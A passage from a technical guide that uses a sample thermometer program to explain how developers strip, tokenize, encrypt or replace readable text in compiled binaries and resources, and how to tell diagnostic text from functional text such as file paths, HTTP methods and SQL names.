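      15   cannot open %s    15
      30   ready              6
      36   %d                 3
```

If Maria deletes the 15 bytes of the error message, "ready" moves to position 15 and "%d" to position 21. The instructions have not changed, so `puts` still reads from position 30, which is now past the last literal, and prints whatever bytes are there. The linker could have adjusted the addresses, but a finished program normally has no list of the instructions that contain them.

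A developer can overwrite an error message in a compiled program, for example with zero bytes, provided that no other code uses the bytes that hold the message. This doesn't make the file smaller, and it misses short strings that the compiler has put inside instructions. If the developer has the source code, they can keep the message out of the binary when they compile it.

### What a format string does

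The format string "cannot open %s" contains instructions as well as wording. `printf` receives its arguments without any record of their types, so it uses the format string to determine them. `%s` indicates that the argument is the address of some text, and `%d` that it is a whole number.

If Maria shortens the message to "E1 %d" in the finished program, `printf` prints a meaningless number derived from the address of the path. Removing the original `%s` without replacing it is harmless, because `printf` ignores arguments that the format string does not use. But if she changes "%d" to "%s" in the line that prints the temperature, `printf` treats a number such as 69 as an address, and the program crashes. Compilers can warn about these mismatches in source code, but nothing checks an edited binary.

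Programs also use format strings to build text they need to run, such as file paths. A program that reads several thermometers might build each path from "/dev/sensor%d". If a tool removed every format string, the program could not find the thermometers, so the tool should change only text passed to logging functions.

### Leaving messages out of the build

A developer can give each message a level of importance and compile only the messages above a minimum. Maria could define a logging macro like this:

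```c
#define MIN_LEVEL 2   /* 0 = info, 1 = warning, 2 = error */
#define LOG(level, ...) \
    do { if ((level) >= MIN_LEVEL) printf(__VA_ARGS__); } while (0)

LOG(0, "opening %s", path);
```

An optimising compiler deletes the call in the last line because it can determine that 0 is never at least 2. Nothing else refers to "opening %s", so the compiler doesn't store it. *Kernel Diet* describes an unofficial patch that uses the same method to remove less important messages from the Linux kernel.

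The method works only if the levels are fixed at compile time. If `MIN_LEVEL` were a variable that users could change, the program would have to contain every message. The method also deletes the arguments along with the call. If Maria wrote `LOG(0, "read %d", celsius = fgetc(sensor))`, raising the minimum level would stop the program from reading the thermometer. Disabling an assertion that does necessary work causes the same problem.

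Disabling assertions with `NDEBUG` removes the checks along with their text. Abseil, Google's library of C++ components, can remove the text alone. Its `CHECK` macro stops the program if a condition is false:

```cpp
CHECK(celsius >= 0) << "no data from sensor";
```

If Maria sets Abseil's minimum level above "fatal", the compiler drops both the message and the text of the condition. The program still tests the condition. According to a comment in Abseil's source code, it aborts without printing anything if the test fails, so a faulty sensor would still stop the program.

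The Linux kernel prints its messages with the `printk` function. In *[PATCH] clean up kernel messages* (2005), Mackall proposed an option to disable it. When disabled, `printk` becomes an empty function that returns 0, so the compiler can discard the calls and their text. The option's help text warns that disabling `printk` makes problems very difficult to diagnose and strongly discourages doing so.

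Turning off `printk` did not remove all the messages. Morton (2005) wrote in *Re* that some older versions of GCC kept the text in the kernel even though the function did nothing with it. *[PATCH] kernel* (2012) reported that the text of kernel warnings also remained, because warnings went through a different function. Removing the warnings saved 17,953 bytes from about 1.2 MB of code and constants.

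Microsoft's *Trimming options* describes a .NET setting, `UseSystemResourceKeys`, that removes the exception messages of the `System` libraries and makes the program show a resource ID instead. These IDs are often short descriptions, such as `Arg_KeyNotFound`, so some readable text remains. The setting doesn't affect messages in the developer's own code.

### Replacing a message with a number

String tokenization replaces each message in the program with a number, called a token. Developers keep a table that pairs the tokens with the text, so they can still read the messages later. The method is common in firmware, the software stored on small devices, where memory is scarce.

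Pigweed, Google's collection of libraries for such devices, includes a tokenizer. To use it, Maria would replace `printf("cannot open %s", path)` with a call to a logging macro. According to Pigweed's *Tokenization*, the build then calculates the token from the text with a hash function. The Python code in Pigweed (2020) starts with the length of the text, which is 14 here. It multiplies the code of each character by a power of 65,599, adds the result to the total, and keeps only the lowest 32 bits:

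```
length                                    14
c       99 ×      65,599   gives     6,494,315
a       97 ×   8,261,505   gives   807,860,300
n      110 × 780,587,199   gives   773,106,270
...
s                          gives   168,404,885
```

The total falls at "n" because it has passed 2³² and the function drops the higher bits. The final number is 0a09a795 in hexadecimal. The compiler puts this number in the code in place of the text's address and puts the text in a separate section, which Pigweed excludes from the final binary.

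When the thermometer is missing, the program doesn't assemble a sentence. It writes the token, with the lowest byte first, followed by the argument:

```
95 a7 09 0a                           token
0c                                    length of the argument (12)
2f 64 65 76 2f 73 65 6e 73 6f 72 30   /dev/sensor0
```

These 17 bytes replace the 24 characters of "cannot open /dev/sensor0". The program no longer has a format string that specifies the argument types, so the macro works them out during compilation and passes them along with the token. Messages with numbers shrink more, because a small whole number takes only one or two bytes. In Pigweed's example, "This is an example: -1!" goes from 23 bytes to 5. If the log can contain only text, Pigweed can write those 5 bytes as the 9 characters `$Zm4BSwE=`.

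After the build, a tool copies the tokens and their texts into a table. Maria's entry would look like this in the format of Pigweed's *Token databases*, where the empty middle column is for the date when a message was removed from the program:

```
0a09a795, ,"cannot open %s"
```

To read a log, a decoder looks up the first four bytes of each message. If the matching entry contains `%s`, the decoder then reads a length and a text and prints the completed message, such as "cannot open /dev/sensor0". If no entry matches, Pigweed's decoder prints an error such as "unknown token 0a09a795".

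When developers install a program on a small device, they normally copy only the parts of the file that load into memory, so the section with the messages never reaches the device. Maria's Linux program runs directly from the file that the linker wrote, so she would have to delete that section before releasing the file.

A compiler bug can also leave text in the firmware. GCC versions before 14 put tokenized strings from C++ template functions in `.rodata`, with the ordinary constants. Pigweed includes instructions for the linker that move them to the right section.

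### When two messages get the same token

Like symbol names, different messages can have the same hash. Among 10,000 messages there are 10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 = 49,995,000 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 4,294,967,296 chance of sharing a 32-bit token. The expected number of matching pairs is therefore about 0.0116, and the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−0.0116) ≈ 0.012, or about 1.2 per cent.

This fits Pigweed's own table, which gives a 1 per cent chance of a collision at 9,300 messages and a 50 per cent chance at 77,000. Shorter tokens collide with far fewer messages, and with 16 bits, 300 are enough for a 50 per cent chance.

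A collision makes the log ambiguous but doesn't affect how the program runs, because the program never looks up a token. The decoder gives priority to texts whose arguments fit the data and to texts that nobody has marked as removed. A developer can also reword one of the two messages slightly, which gives it a new token.

The risk that two messages get the same token depends on how many messages are in the table, which may include old ones. The project in Pigweed's case study never deleted any, so that developers could still read logs from older versions. Pigweed advises against putting line numbers in the text because every edit that moved a message would add a new entry to the table. In C, the hash covers only a limited number of characters, so two long messages of equal length get the same token if they differ only beyond that limit.

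### defmt and Zephyr

Other systems avoid collisions by using an address as the number. defmt, a logging library for Rust firmware, stores each message as the name of a symbol in a section that doesn't go into the device's memory. Ferrous Systems, the company behind it, uses `nm` to list the messages. For a Rust version of Maria's program, the list might look like this, with column headings added:

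```
address    size       type   name
00000000   00000001   N      opening sensor
00000001   00000001   N      ready
00000002   00000001   N      sensor unplugged
```

Each symbol takes up one byte of the section, so the linker gives the messages the addresses 0, 1, 2 and so on. The device sends only this address, which should fit in one or two bytes according to Ferrous Systems' *Interned strings*. The company now marks the design chapter of its manual as outdated, but the code of defmt 1.1.0 still uses a symbol's address as a 16-bit number. Because the messages are in the symbol table, `strip` can delete them, but a developer who wants to read the logs has to keep an unstripped copy of the program.

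Zephyr, an operating system for small devices, has a similar feature called dictionary logging. This feature replaces each fixed string in the log with the string's address in the built program, according to Zephyr's *CONFIG_LOG_DICTIONARY_SUPPORT*. A separate tool uses a JSON file from the build to turn the log back into readable text.

In Zephyr, shortening the log does not by itself remove the text from the device, which requires a separate setting. According to Chruściński and Leung's code changes (2024), dictionary logging used to switch on another option that kept the text in the binary. The text also has to stay if the program assembles its log messages entirely at run time, because the code then reads the format string to determine which arguments to include.

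| | Pigweed | defmt | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the log | 32-bit hash of the text | address of a symbol | address of the text |
| Collisions | possible | none | none |
| Same number in the next build | yes, if the text is the same | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| Table for decoding | one file for many builds | the linked file of that build | a JSON file from that build |

With defmt or Zephyr, a developer needs to know which build produced a log before reading it, because decoding it with another build's table might produce a believable but false message. With Pigweed, one table can serve every released version.

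### Encrypting messages

Encryption keeps the text in the program but hides it from a simple scan. The build encrypts each literal, and the program decrypts it just before use. One simple scheme XORs each byte with a fixed number, such as 42, which flips the byte's bits wherever the number has a 1. Repeating the operation restores the original. With 42, `strings` shows "cannot open %s" as two fragments, "IKDDE^" and "EZOD".

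Encryption also works for functional text, unlike the other methods. The program can decrypt "/dev/sensor0" before passing the path to `fopen`, so the thermometer still works. But anyone who records the program's requests to the operating system will see the path.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Malicious Third-Party Dependencies* (2023) describes how attackers hide text in software packages that other programmers use. Some use common encodings such as Base64, which are easy to reverse. Others compress the text, split it into pieces or encrypt it with a standard algorithm such as AES. Strong encryption makes analysis harder, but a program that decrypts its text without outside help must contain the key or a way to calculate it.

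An analyst can recover encrypted text without breaking the encryption. FLOSS simulates the code that decrypts the text, and *ReSMT* (2025) notes that running a program in a controlled environment reveals strings that are readable only then. Encryption also makes a program larger, since the encrypted text takes up about as much space as the original and the program needs extra code to decrypt it.

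### How much space removal saves

The published savings come from developers who measured their own work.

| What they removed | Reported saving | Source |
|---|---|---|
| most Linux kernel messages | about 375 KB on a laptop, nearly 100 KB on minimal kernels | Mackall |
| remaining kernel warnings | about 1 per cent of a small kernel | *[PATCH] kernel* |
| log and assertion text in one product | firmware up to 18 per cent smaller, logs over 50 per cent smaller | Pigweed |

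The kernel figures date from 2005 and 2012 and include the instructions that printed the messages as well as the text. Pigweed doesn't name its product, and its "up to 18 per cent" is the best result among several firmware images. For defmt, Ferrous Systems' *Interned strings* gives only an example, which it calls contrived, of a 43-byte sentence shrinking to at most two bytes in the log. None of these figures shows how much text to expect in an ordinary desktop program.

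### Problems after the message is gone

Other software may depend on the wording of a program's messages. Suppose a script starts Maria's program and waits for the word "ready" before asking for a temperature. The message looks purely diagnostic in the binary, but if Maria removes it, the script waits forever. Tests that compare a program's output with expected text also fail when that text is removed.

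Many Linux administrators run monitoring programs that react to particular kernel messages, although the kernel documentation's *Printk Index* stresses that the wording of a message is never guaranteed. The kernel therefore has an index of the format strings in the running kernel, which a monitoring program can use to detect that a message has changed or disappeared. *printk*, the change that introduced the index, gives this as its purpose. The index also adds text, because it stores each message's source file and function name.

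String arguments can still leave readable text in the log. In Maria's tokenized message, 12 of the 17 bytes spell "/dev/sensor0". A sample hexadecimal log in Zephyr's *Dictionary-based logging* contains the sequence `64796e616d696320737472`, which spells "dynamic str". If an argument is a string literal, as in `LOG("state: %s", "overheated")`, the word "overheated" also stays in the binary. Pigweed and defmt both let developers tokenize such arguments separately. Developers can't do this for text that arrives while the program runs, such as a file name typed by a user.

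The program's users lose the most. Someone whose thermometer is unplugged now sees a number, or nothing, and can't tell what to fix without asking Maria. The company in Pigweed's case study built decoders into its command-line tools and two Android apps. Those apps included the table of messages, so anyone with a copy of either app could extract the text. A developer who removes messages to keep them secret has to keep the table private and decode the logs for users.

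### Checking that a message is absent

A build setting may not have the effect that the developer expects, as the kernel warnings and Zephyr's dictionary logging showed, so it is worth searching the finished file. Maria can search one build that should contain the message and one that should not:

```
grep -c "cannot" sensor-before    # should print 1 or more
grep -c "cannot" sensor-after     # should print 0
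```

The first search confirms that the method can find the message. The search term is short because a longer one could miss text that the compiler has split between instructions. Finding no matches doesn't rule out encrypted text or text in another encoding, such as UTF-16.

A script by Ioffe for glog, another Google logging library, automates this kind of comparison. It runs `strings` on three builds with different minimum log levels and checks that the first contains all five kinds of test message, the second only three, and the last none.

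The test program in Abseil's *Tests for stripping of literal strings* (2022) searches its own file for the text of a log message. If the search code contained that text, the compiler would store it in the binary and the search would always succeed. The test therefore logs the message in Base64, an encoding that turns any data into letters, digits and a few other characters. For the phrase "StrippingTest.Literal", the logged text is "U3RyaXBwaW5nVGVzdC5MaXRlcmFs". The search code stores only the plain phrase and encodes it while running, so the encoded text can be in the file only if the compiler kept the log message.

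Abseil's control test looks for one text that must be in the file and one that must not, so a developer can check it before relying on the other results. Abseil skips all these tests in unoptimised builds, because the compiler might not delete unused code there. Even in optimised builds, if the program chooses a message's level while running, the compiler has to keep the text unless the minimum level excludes every possible level. Abseil doesn't expect Microsoft's compiler or builds for Apple systems to remove the text even then.

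## Removing user-interface text and other resources

Maria's program prints its messages in a terminal. If she adds windows and menus, most of the new text will probably be in resources rather than in the code, so that translators can change it without recompiling anything. Text in resources is also easier to find and replace. But some systems use the English sentence itself to look up its translation, so that sentence stays in the code.

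### How programs package interface text

Windows gives each kind of resource a type number. Microsoft's *Resource Types* lists menus as type 4, dialog boxes as 5, string tables as 6, version notices as 16 and manifests as 24. A version notice contains the product name, company and version that Windows shows in a file's properties. A manifest is a short XML text that describes what the program needs from Windows.

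In the source code, Maria might call an entry in the string table `IDS_READY`. The compiler replaces this name with a number, such as 35, which is the text's only identifier in the finished program. According to Microsoft's *Resource File Formats*, a dialog box is a header followed by one record for each control, such as a button. Each record holds the control's label, position and size, so deleting the whole resource would also delete the window. Menus, dialog boxes, string tables and version notices store their text in UTF-16, which a default `strings` scan misses.

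Android developers write interface text in a file called `strings.xml` and refer to it in code by a name such as `R.string.ready`. The build turns the name into a number and puts the text in a resource table, `resources.arsc`. Unlike a Windows string table, this table normally keeps the name "ready" as well. Android's packaging tool can replace all such names with a single meaningless name, but code that looks up a resource by name then fails.

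Apple's apps use strings files, which pair a key with a text. Each language has its own folder, such as `es.lproj` for Spanish. Newer projects keep all languages in one String Catalog, but Nichols (2023) explains that Apple's development tool converts it back into the older formats when compiling the app. Apple's interface files, called nibs, describe the layout of a window and usually include its labels in the original language, so those labels remain after the translations are deleted.

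### Numbers and sentences as keys

Many Linux programs use gettext, a translation system that reads a separate catalogue file for each language. Maria would write `puts(gettext("ready"))`, and the GNU manual explains that the original string is itself the key. The catalogue therefore has to contain the English as well as the translation. Following GNU's description of the format, a minimal Spanish catalogue for two of her messages would take up 108 bytes. The first 60 contain a header and two tables with the length and position of each text, and the rest is the text:

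```
position   text
      60   cannot open %s
      75   ready
      81   no se puede abrir %s
     102   listo
```

To translate "ready", gettext searches the table of originals, finds it in second place and returns the second translation, "listo". If it finds no match, it returns the string that the program passed in. Deleting every catalogue therefore removes all the Spanish text, but all the English text remains in the program.

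Maria could replace "ready" with "m2" in the source code. If she doesn't also change the key in the Spanish catalogue, Spanish users see "m2" too, because the keys no longer match. If she changes both and rebuilds the catalogue, the Spanish works again, and she can supply "ready" in a new English catalogue. This applies consistent renaming to sentences. However, according to the Arch Linux manual page, gettext returns the key in the "C" locale, the plain language setting that many scripts use. Anyone who runs the program that way sees "m2" even with the English catalogue installed.

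A program that looks up its messages by a separate key can still contain the English text. An older system, catgets, looks up messages by number, but the programmer also passes the original sentence as a default in case the lookup fails. That sentence is compiled into the program like any other string literal.

In Apple's system, the developer chooses the key that an app uses to look up each piece of text. Apple's *String Resources* gives two example keys, the menu text "Insert Element" and "ErrorString_1". If an app finds no text for a key, it shows the key itself, according to Apple's *CFCopyLocalizedString*.

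Qt, a framework for graphical programs, has an optional system of text IDs. The programmer writes `qtTrId("msg.open")` and puts the English, "Open file", in a special comment above it. The compiler discards the comment, and a separate tool copies the English into the translation file. An ID such as "msg.open" is still partly readable, so a programmer who wants no words in the program can use an ID such as "m1" instead.

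| System | Lookup key | What happens if the text is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Windows string table | a number | the program receives no text |
| Android | a number | the app stops with an error |
| Apple strings files | any text, often the English | the user sees the key |
| gettext | the original sentence | the user sees that sentence |
| Qt text IDs | an identifier | the user sees the identifier |

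The Android failure is easy to miss. In an example from Google's *Localize your app*, an app has two English strings, but its default file contains only one of them. Android uses the default file for every language without its own translation, so the app may work on a phone set to English but stop with an error on a phone set to another language.

### Windows' language-neutral programs

Windows shows that text can be separated from code on a large scale. Microsoft built Windows Vista as a language-neutral system, in which one set of programs serves every language and separate files supply the text. This technology is called the Multilingual User Interface (MUI). Microsoft's *Overview of MUI* reports that the number of supported languages rose from 30 in Windows 98 to almost 100 in Vista.

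If Maria used it, her files would look like this:

```
thermo\sensor.exe                 code and shared resources
thermo\en-US\sensor.exe.mui       English text
thermo\es-ES\sensor.exe.mui       Spanish text
```

The programmer's code requests text 35 in the usual way, and Windows finds it in the right language file. As with string tokenization, the program contains a number and the words are stored elsewhere. Microsoft's *MUI Resource Management* explains that Windows loads a language file only if its checksum matches the program's and its language matches the folder name. Without these checks, a file left over from an older version might supply the wrong sentence for number 35.

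A "language-neutral" file can still contain text. Microsoft's *Resource Utilities* shows the record that divides the resources of Shell32.dll, a central Windows library, between a language-neutral main file and a language file. Menus, dialog boxes, strings and keyboard shortcuts are only in the language file. The manifest is only in the main file, and both files contain a version notice, icons and bitmap images. The main file also has resource types named "XML" and "TYPELIB", which probably contain more text.

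The same documentation describes MUIRCT, a tool that splits an existing program into a main file and a language file. With one kind of configuration file, it copies the strings and menus into the language file but also leaves them in the main file. Maria should therefore list the main file's resources after the split.

Deleting one language file may only change the language in which the text appears. According to Microsoft's *User Interface Language Management*, Windows tries a list of languages that combines the settings of the running program, the user and the system. If none of them has a matching file, Windows tries a last-resort language recorded in the program. The text in that language can be in the language-neutral file itself, according to Microsoft's *Representing the Correct Language to the User*.

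If no language file is available, the program may not run at all. Microsoft's *The Case of the Notepad that Wouldn't Run*, from 2006, describes an engineer who copied Vista's text editor, Notepad, to another folder. When he started the copy, nothing happened. A debugger showed that it failed to load its keyboard shortcuts and then exited. He compared the file accesses of a successful run and a failed one and found that only the successful run had read the language file, `Notepad.exe.mui`. After he copied that file into an `En-us` folder beside the program, Notepad started.

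The words in a language file may be there only for people to read, but the program uses the keyboard shortcut table in the same file. Maria should therefore replace the words rather than delete the file.

NTCore examined how Windows connects a program to its separate language file. Notepad still ran after both files were renamed, but not after one of the two stored checksums was changed. Separating the files also requires a loader that searches for language files. Wine, which runs Windows programs on other operating systems, needs this search too, and in *kernelbase*, Schulstad proposed a patch to add it.

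If a program's language file is missing, the program cannot load the error message from it. A sample program in Microsoft's *MUI* looks up its ordinary text by number but keeps its failure messages in the code as fixed English.

### Replacing text with placeholders

The easiest way to remove interface text from a program with translations is to treat the placeholders as another language. Maria exports the English texts, gives each one a different placeholder, makes the result the default language and deletes all the others. She cannot replace every character, because the program or Windows interprets some of them:

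| Original | Replacement | What has to stay |
|---|---|---|
| `Cancel` | `T1` | nothing |
| `&Save readings\tCtrl+S` | `&S2\tCtrl+S` | the `&` and the letter after it |
| `%1 is at %2 degrees` | `T3 %1 %2` | both argument markers |
| `Text files\|*.txt` | `T4\|*.txt` | the divider and the file pattern |

In a Windows menu, `&` makes the next letter a keyboard shortcut, so "&Save" responds to the S key while the menu is open. If two items in a menu share a letter, pressing it no longer selects either one directly. The text "Ctrl+S" is only a reminder for the user, because the working shortcut is in a separate table. A developer could delete the reminder, but users would then have to remember the shortcut. If the reminder stays, someone reading the program's text can guess that the item saves something.

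The markers `%1` and `%2` show where the program inserts the sensor's name and the temperature. Android has similar markers, such as `%1$s`, and Google recommends enclosing them in an `<xliff:g>` tag so that translators don't change them. A replacement tool can also leave tagged markers unchanged, but it has to recognise any that a developer forgot to tag.

The last row comes from a window for choosing a file. If a tool replaced the whole text, the window would no longer list Maria's saved readings. String tables can contain other functional text, such as web addresses or the names of settings.

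After replacing the text, Maria should open every window in the program. Short placeholders rarely overflow their space, but a button that adjusts to its label may become too narrow to tap, and a column may almost disappear. Padding each placeholder with neutral characters to about the length of the original text prevents this, although the lengths then give a reader a small clue about the original. Blind users also lose the spoken label, since a screen reader now announces a button as "T1". Automated tests that find a button by its label fail too.

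NTCore reports that the standard Windows function for changing resources in a finished program fails on files that contain a MUI record. The workaround was to rename the record from "MUI" to "CUI", edit the other resources and restore the name. Editing the resources also invalidates the file's digital signature.

### Finding wording fixed in the code

Replacing every resource doesn't affect text that a programmer wrote directly into the code. Pseudo-localization exposes it by replacing the resource text with marked fake text that a tester can still read. Google's *Test your app with pseudolocales* describes the version built into Android, which adds accents to the letters, makes each text longer and puts brackets around it. If Maria's app shows two messages, a tester might see:

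```
[Šéñšöŕ ûñþļûĝĝéð one two]
Try again
```

"Sensor unplugged" came from the resource table. "Try again" has no accents, so it is probably a string literal, though it might also come from a server or from something the user typed. If it is a literal, Maria has to move it into `strings.xml` before she can replace it along with the other strings.

The brackets show which sentences the code assembles from parts. "[Šéñšöŕ one] 3 [îš ûñþļûĝĝéð one]" is two resources with a number between them. A tool would give each part its own placeholder, and anyone who later restores the wording needs to know that the parts belong together.

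To run the test, Maria adds `pseudoLocalesEnabled true` to the settings of her test build and selects "English (XA)" as the phone's language. Lew (2019) warns in *Android Pseudolocalization Update* about another build setting, `resConfigs`, which limits the languages in an app. If it lists only English and French, the build discards the fake language and the app looks unchanged, so a tester could wrongly conclude that all the app's text is fixed in the code.

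Apple's *CFBundle_Strings.c* also includes an option that logs each missing text and shows its key in capital letters. All these tests cover only the screens that someone opens, so they can miss an error message for a rare fault. Searching the binary for string literals helps find the remaining text.

### Text that a string scan does not see

Microsoft's *Windows Resource Files* advises developers to put every part of the interface that needs translation into resources, including pictures. If a picture contains the word "Start", the file stores it as pixels instead of letters, so `strings` cannot find it. Windows icons can also contain compressed images. Maria can extract the images and look at them, or run character recognition software on a large collection. She can also check their metadata, which may include a title, an author's name or a description.

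A developer can remove a word from a picture by redrawing the picture without it or substituting a blank one with the same dimensions and format. Google recommends keeping the wording of generated images in `strings.xml` and regenerating the images after translation. Replacing the text in that file then also replaces the pictures, if the build reruns the image generator.

Fonts contain the shapes of letters and readable text, such as the names of the font and its designer. Developers sometimes cut a font down to the characters that their app uses. The remaining characters can reveal something about the missing text, for example that it was in Greek.

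Spoken instructions are stored in audio files, so a person has to listen to them or use speech recognition. Replacing a recording with silence is safer than replacing it with an empty file, which the program may fail to open. If the program waits for the recording to finish, the silence should be as long as the original.

Windows resource type 23 holds web pages, and type 10 holds raw data, which can be anything from a help document to another program. A scan finds the words in an uncompressed web page but usually misses those in a PDF, because PDFs usually compress their text. Android apps are ZIP archives, so they have to be unpacked before scanning. The visible sentences of a web page can be replaced, but scripts in the page may depend on its other text.

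### What the operating system reads

Windows reads the manifest before the program starts. An example manifest in Microsoft's *Resource files (C++)* specifies version 6 of the library that draws buttons and lists. Its description, "Your app description here", is only for people, so Maria can blank it. If she deletes the whole manifest, Windows supplies an older version of the library. The program then looks old-fashioned, or fails to start if it needs a function that only version 6 has.

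Windows can act on the words in the version notice, even though they look like text for people. According to Microsoft's *New UAC Technologies for Windows Vista*, Windows searches the file name, version notice, manifest and certain string-table entries for signs that a program is an installer. If it finds any, it asks the user for administrator permission. The search applies only when a user without administrator rights starts a 32-bit program whose manifest does not specify the permissions it needs.

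Microsoft's *Windows Installer SDK Tools and UAC Prompts* describes how Windows asked for permission to run the tool msidb.exe, which did not need it, because the tool's version notice contained the word "Installer". Removing that word could have prevented the prompt. In an old program that really is an installer, the same edit could suppress a prompt the program needs, and the installation would then fail because the program could not write to protected folders.

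| Resource | What reads it | What Maria can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Windows | the description |
| Version notice | Windows, installers and people | most wording, after checking for installer detection; keep the version number |
| Keyboard shortcut table | Windows | nothing, but it contains almost no words |
| Menus and dialog boxes | Windows builds them; people read the labels | the labels, except for shortcut markers |
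| String table | the program, people and sometimes Windows | text that is only for display |
| Pictures and recordings | people | the wording, if a valid file remains |

Phone apps have similar files. An Android app's manifest names the classes that the system starts, and an Apple app's `Info.plist` file names its main program. `Info.plist` also contains sentences that tell the user why the app needs the camera or microphone. Only people read these sentences, but iOS terminates an app that tries to use the camera without one.

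## Text that cannot be removed without changing what the program does

Removing the word "Installer" from a version notice can change how Windows starts the program, even though the word looks like text for people. A string's appearance is therefore a poor guide to whether it is functional text, meaning text that the program's behaviour depends on. A developer can learn more by changing the string and comparing the results.

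### A test for functional text

The test has three steps:

1. Copy the program and replace one string in the copy with different text of the same length. If the string is a message, leave markers such as `%s` alone.
2. Run the original and the copy under the same conditions and compare their behaviour, including the files they open and their exit codes.
3. If anything differs apart from the wording of messages for people, the string is functional.

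| Replaced string | Thermometer plugged in | Thermometer unplugged |
|---|---|---|
| `/dev/sensor0` | error message and exit code 1, instead of a temperature and exit code 0 | only the wording of the error differs |
| `cannot open %s` | no difference | only the wording of the error differs |

The path is functional because the program uses it to open the thermometer, while the message is diagnostic. If Maria tested only with the thermometer unplugged, both strings would look diagnostic, because the program can't open the device whether or not the path is intact.

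The effect of changing a string also depends on what replaces it. The string "r" makes `fopen` open the device for reading. If Maria replaces it with "w", for writing, and her account has permission to write to the device, `fopen` succeeds, but `fgetc` cannot read anything and returns −1. The program multiplies this by 9, divides by 5, drops the fraction and adds 32, so it prints 31 degrees without any error. If she changed "r" to "rb" in the source code, the program would behave the same as before, because Linux treats the two modes identically. A tester who tried only "rb" would wrongly conclude that changing the string has no effect.

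### Why passing the test is not proof

A string may affect what a program does only for an input that nobody tested. Suppose a program accepts a four-byte command and uses a certain string for one of the 4,294,967,296 possible commands. A million runs with random commands would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including that command.

Random test runs can be used to estimate an upper limit on how often a replacement changes the result. If it does so in a share *p* of all runs, the chance that *n* independent runs all show no difference is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. After 3,000 runs without a difference, Maria can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the replacement affects fewer than one run in a thousand, if her test runs resemble real use. The affected runs may still be important, such as those in which the sensor is failing.

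No tool can correctly determine for every program which text must stay. For example, a program might perform a long calculation and then open the file "/tmp/result". Removing the path changes what the program does only if the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for all programs.

Many individual strings are easier. Since only `puts` uses "ready", for example, Maria needs to check only whether another program reads that output.

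### An HTTP client with the wrong words

Suppose Maria's program also sends each temperature to a web server. It uses HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to request pages, and sends this text:

```
POST /readings HTTP/1.1
Host: thermo.example
Content-Type: text/plain
Content-Length: 2

69
```

The first word is the method, which identifies the kind of request. The next three lines are headers, each with a name and a value. The body, here the temperature, follows an empty line.

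Suppose a cleaning tool replaces the method and the header names with meaningless letters. The program still links and starts, because these words are string literals. It connects to the server, because the tool left the address alone. But the request fails when the server reads it.

| Replaced word | What the server does |
|---|---|
| `POST` | normally responds with error 501, "Not Implemented" |
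| `Host` | must respond with error 400, "Bad Request" |
| `Content-Type` | ignores the unknown header and may misinterpret the body |
| `Content-Length` | treats the request as having no body, or rejects it |

*UNKNOWN-METHOD*, a web server test, sends the invented method `FOOBAR` and passes if the server responds with 501, 405 or 400. Changing `POST` to `post` can also cause one of these errors, because *HTTP/1.1*, the protocol standard by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, specifies that methods are case-sensitive. Header names are not case-sensitive, so `host` works as well as `Host`.

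A server must reject a request without a `Host` header. *Host Header*, from the same set of tests, says `Host` is the only header for which the standard explicitly requires a 400 response, but the standard also requires a 400 for an invalid `Content-Length`.

Losing an optional header can be harder to notice. Strauss explained on the HTTP working group's mailing list that a server ignores any header it does not check for. If the tool replaces only `Content-Type`, the server may therefore accept the request and store the temperature in the wrong form.

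Replacing only `Content-Length` can produce a confusing error. The standard gives a request a body length of zero if no header indicates a body. The server may then accept the first request as an empty reading and leave "69" waiting in the connection. If the program sends its next request over the same connection, the server reads this line:

```
69POST /readings HTTP/1.1
```

"69POST" is a valid but unknown method, so the server reports a problem with the second request, although the first one caused it.

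HTTP also contains purely diagnostic text. A response begins with a line such as `HTTP/1.1 404 Not Found`, in which only the number 404 matters to the client. Fielding and colleagues advise clients to ignore the words after it, because programs that forward the response may translate or discard them. A server can omit the words but must still send the space after the number.

The next version of the protocol, HTTP/2, has no field for these words. In draft advice to protocol designers, Nottingham (2021) wrote that they have no function in HTTP. In *status reason-phrase missing for H2*, Fandrich (2024) replied to a user who had noticed that curl, a command-line HTTP client, showed "HTTP/1.1 200 OK" for one site and only "HTTP/2 200" for another.

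HTTP/2 also assigns numbers to 61 common headers and values. The method `POST` is the third entry in its table, so a client can send it as the single byte 83 in hexadecimal. A client written to send only that byte could omit the word `POST` from its program, but the server still needs the table to decode the number.

### Renaming at both ends

If Maria writes both the client and the server, she can replace `POST` with `M1` in both programs. The server then recognises the new word and the readings arrive. This is consistent renaming again, but no linker connects the two programs, so she gets no build error if she forgets to change one of them.

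Consistent renaming works in a closed system, where one party controls every program that reads or writes the words. Maria's system may not be closed, because her web host may pass requests through its own gateway, which reads the method and the `Host` header before her server does. If she uses ready-made server software, she has to change the words there too.

Old copies of her own program also make the system more open. They will keep sending `POST`, so the server has to accept both words until nobody uses those copies. The same applies to saved files, as with the thermometer app's settings.

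For HTTP, Maria would do better to leave the standard words alone and rename only those she chose herself. The path `/readings` can become `/r1` because only her client and server use it. She can't rename the `Host` header because software around the world uses the exact spellings in the registry of HTTP header names. IANA, the organisation that keeps the internet's official lists of names and numbers, publishes that registry.

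### Who decides the wording

The same question applies to every interface between programs.

| Text | Example | Who fixes the wording |
|---|---|---|
| System paths | `/dev/null` | the operating system |
| Environment variables | `HOME` | the operating system, or the developer for her own variables |
| Protocols and file formats | `POST`, `%PDF-` | a standard, or the developer for a private format |
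| Database queries | `SELECT celsius FROM readings` | the database software for `SELECT` and `FROM`; whoever created the database for the rest |
| Command-line options | `--celsius` | the developer, until other people's scripts use them |
| Embedded scripts | `document.title` | the script's language and the program that runs it |
| Graphics code | `gl_Position` | the graphics language |

A wrong path usually causes an error, but a wrong environment variable name often doesn't. If a program looks up `HXME` instead of `HOME`, it finds no such variable. Many programs then use a default value, so the user's settings seem to disappear.

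Suppose Maria saves her readings in SQLite, a small database system that many phone apps use. The names `readings` and `celsius` are in her program's queries and in the database file. She can rename the `celsius` column to `c1` with one command, but she has to run it on every user's existing file. If she forgets and her program queries `c1`, SQLite normally reports that the column does not exist. But if the query puts the name in double quotation marks, SQLite by default treats an unknown name as ordinary text. `SELECT "c1" FROM readings` then returns the text "c1" once for every saved reading, without reporting an error.

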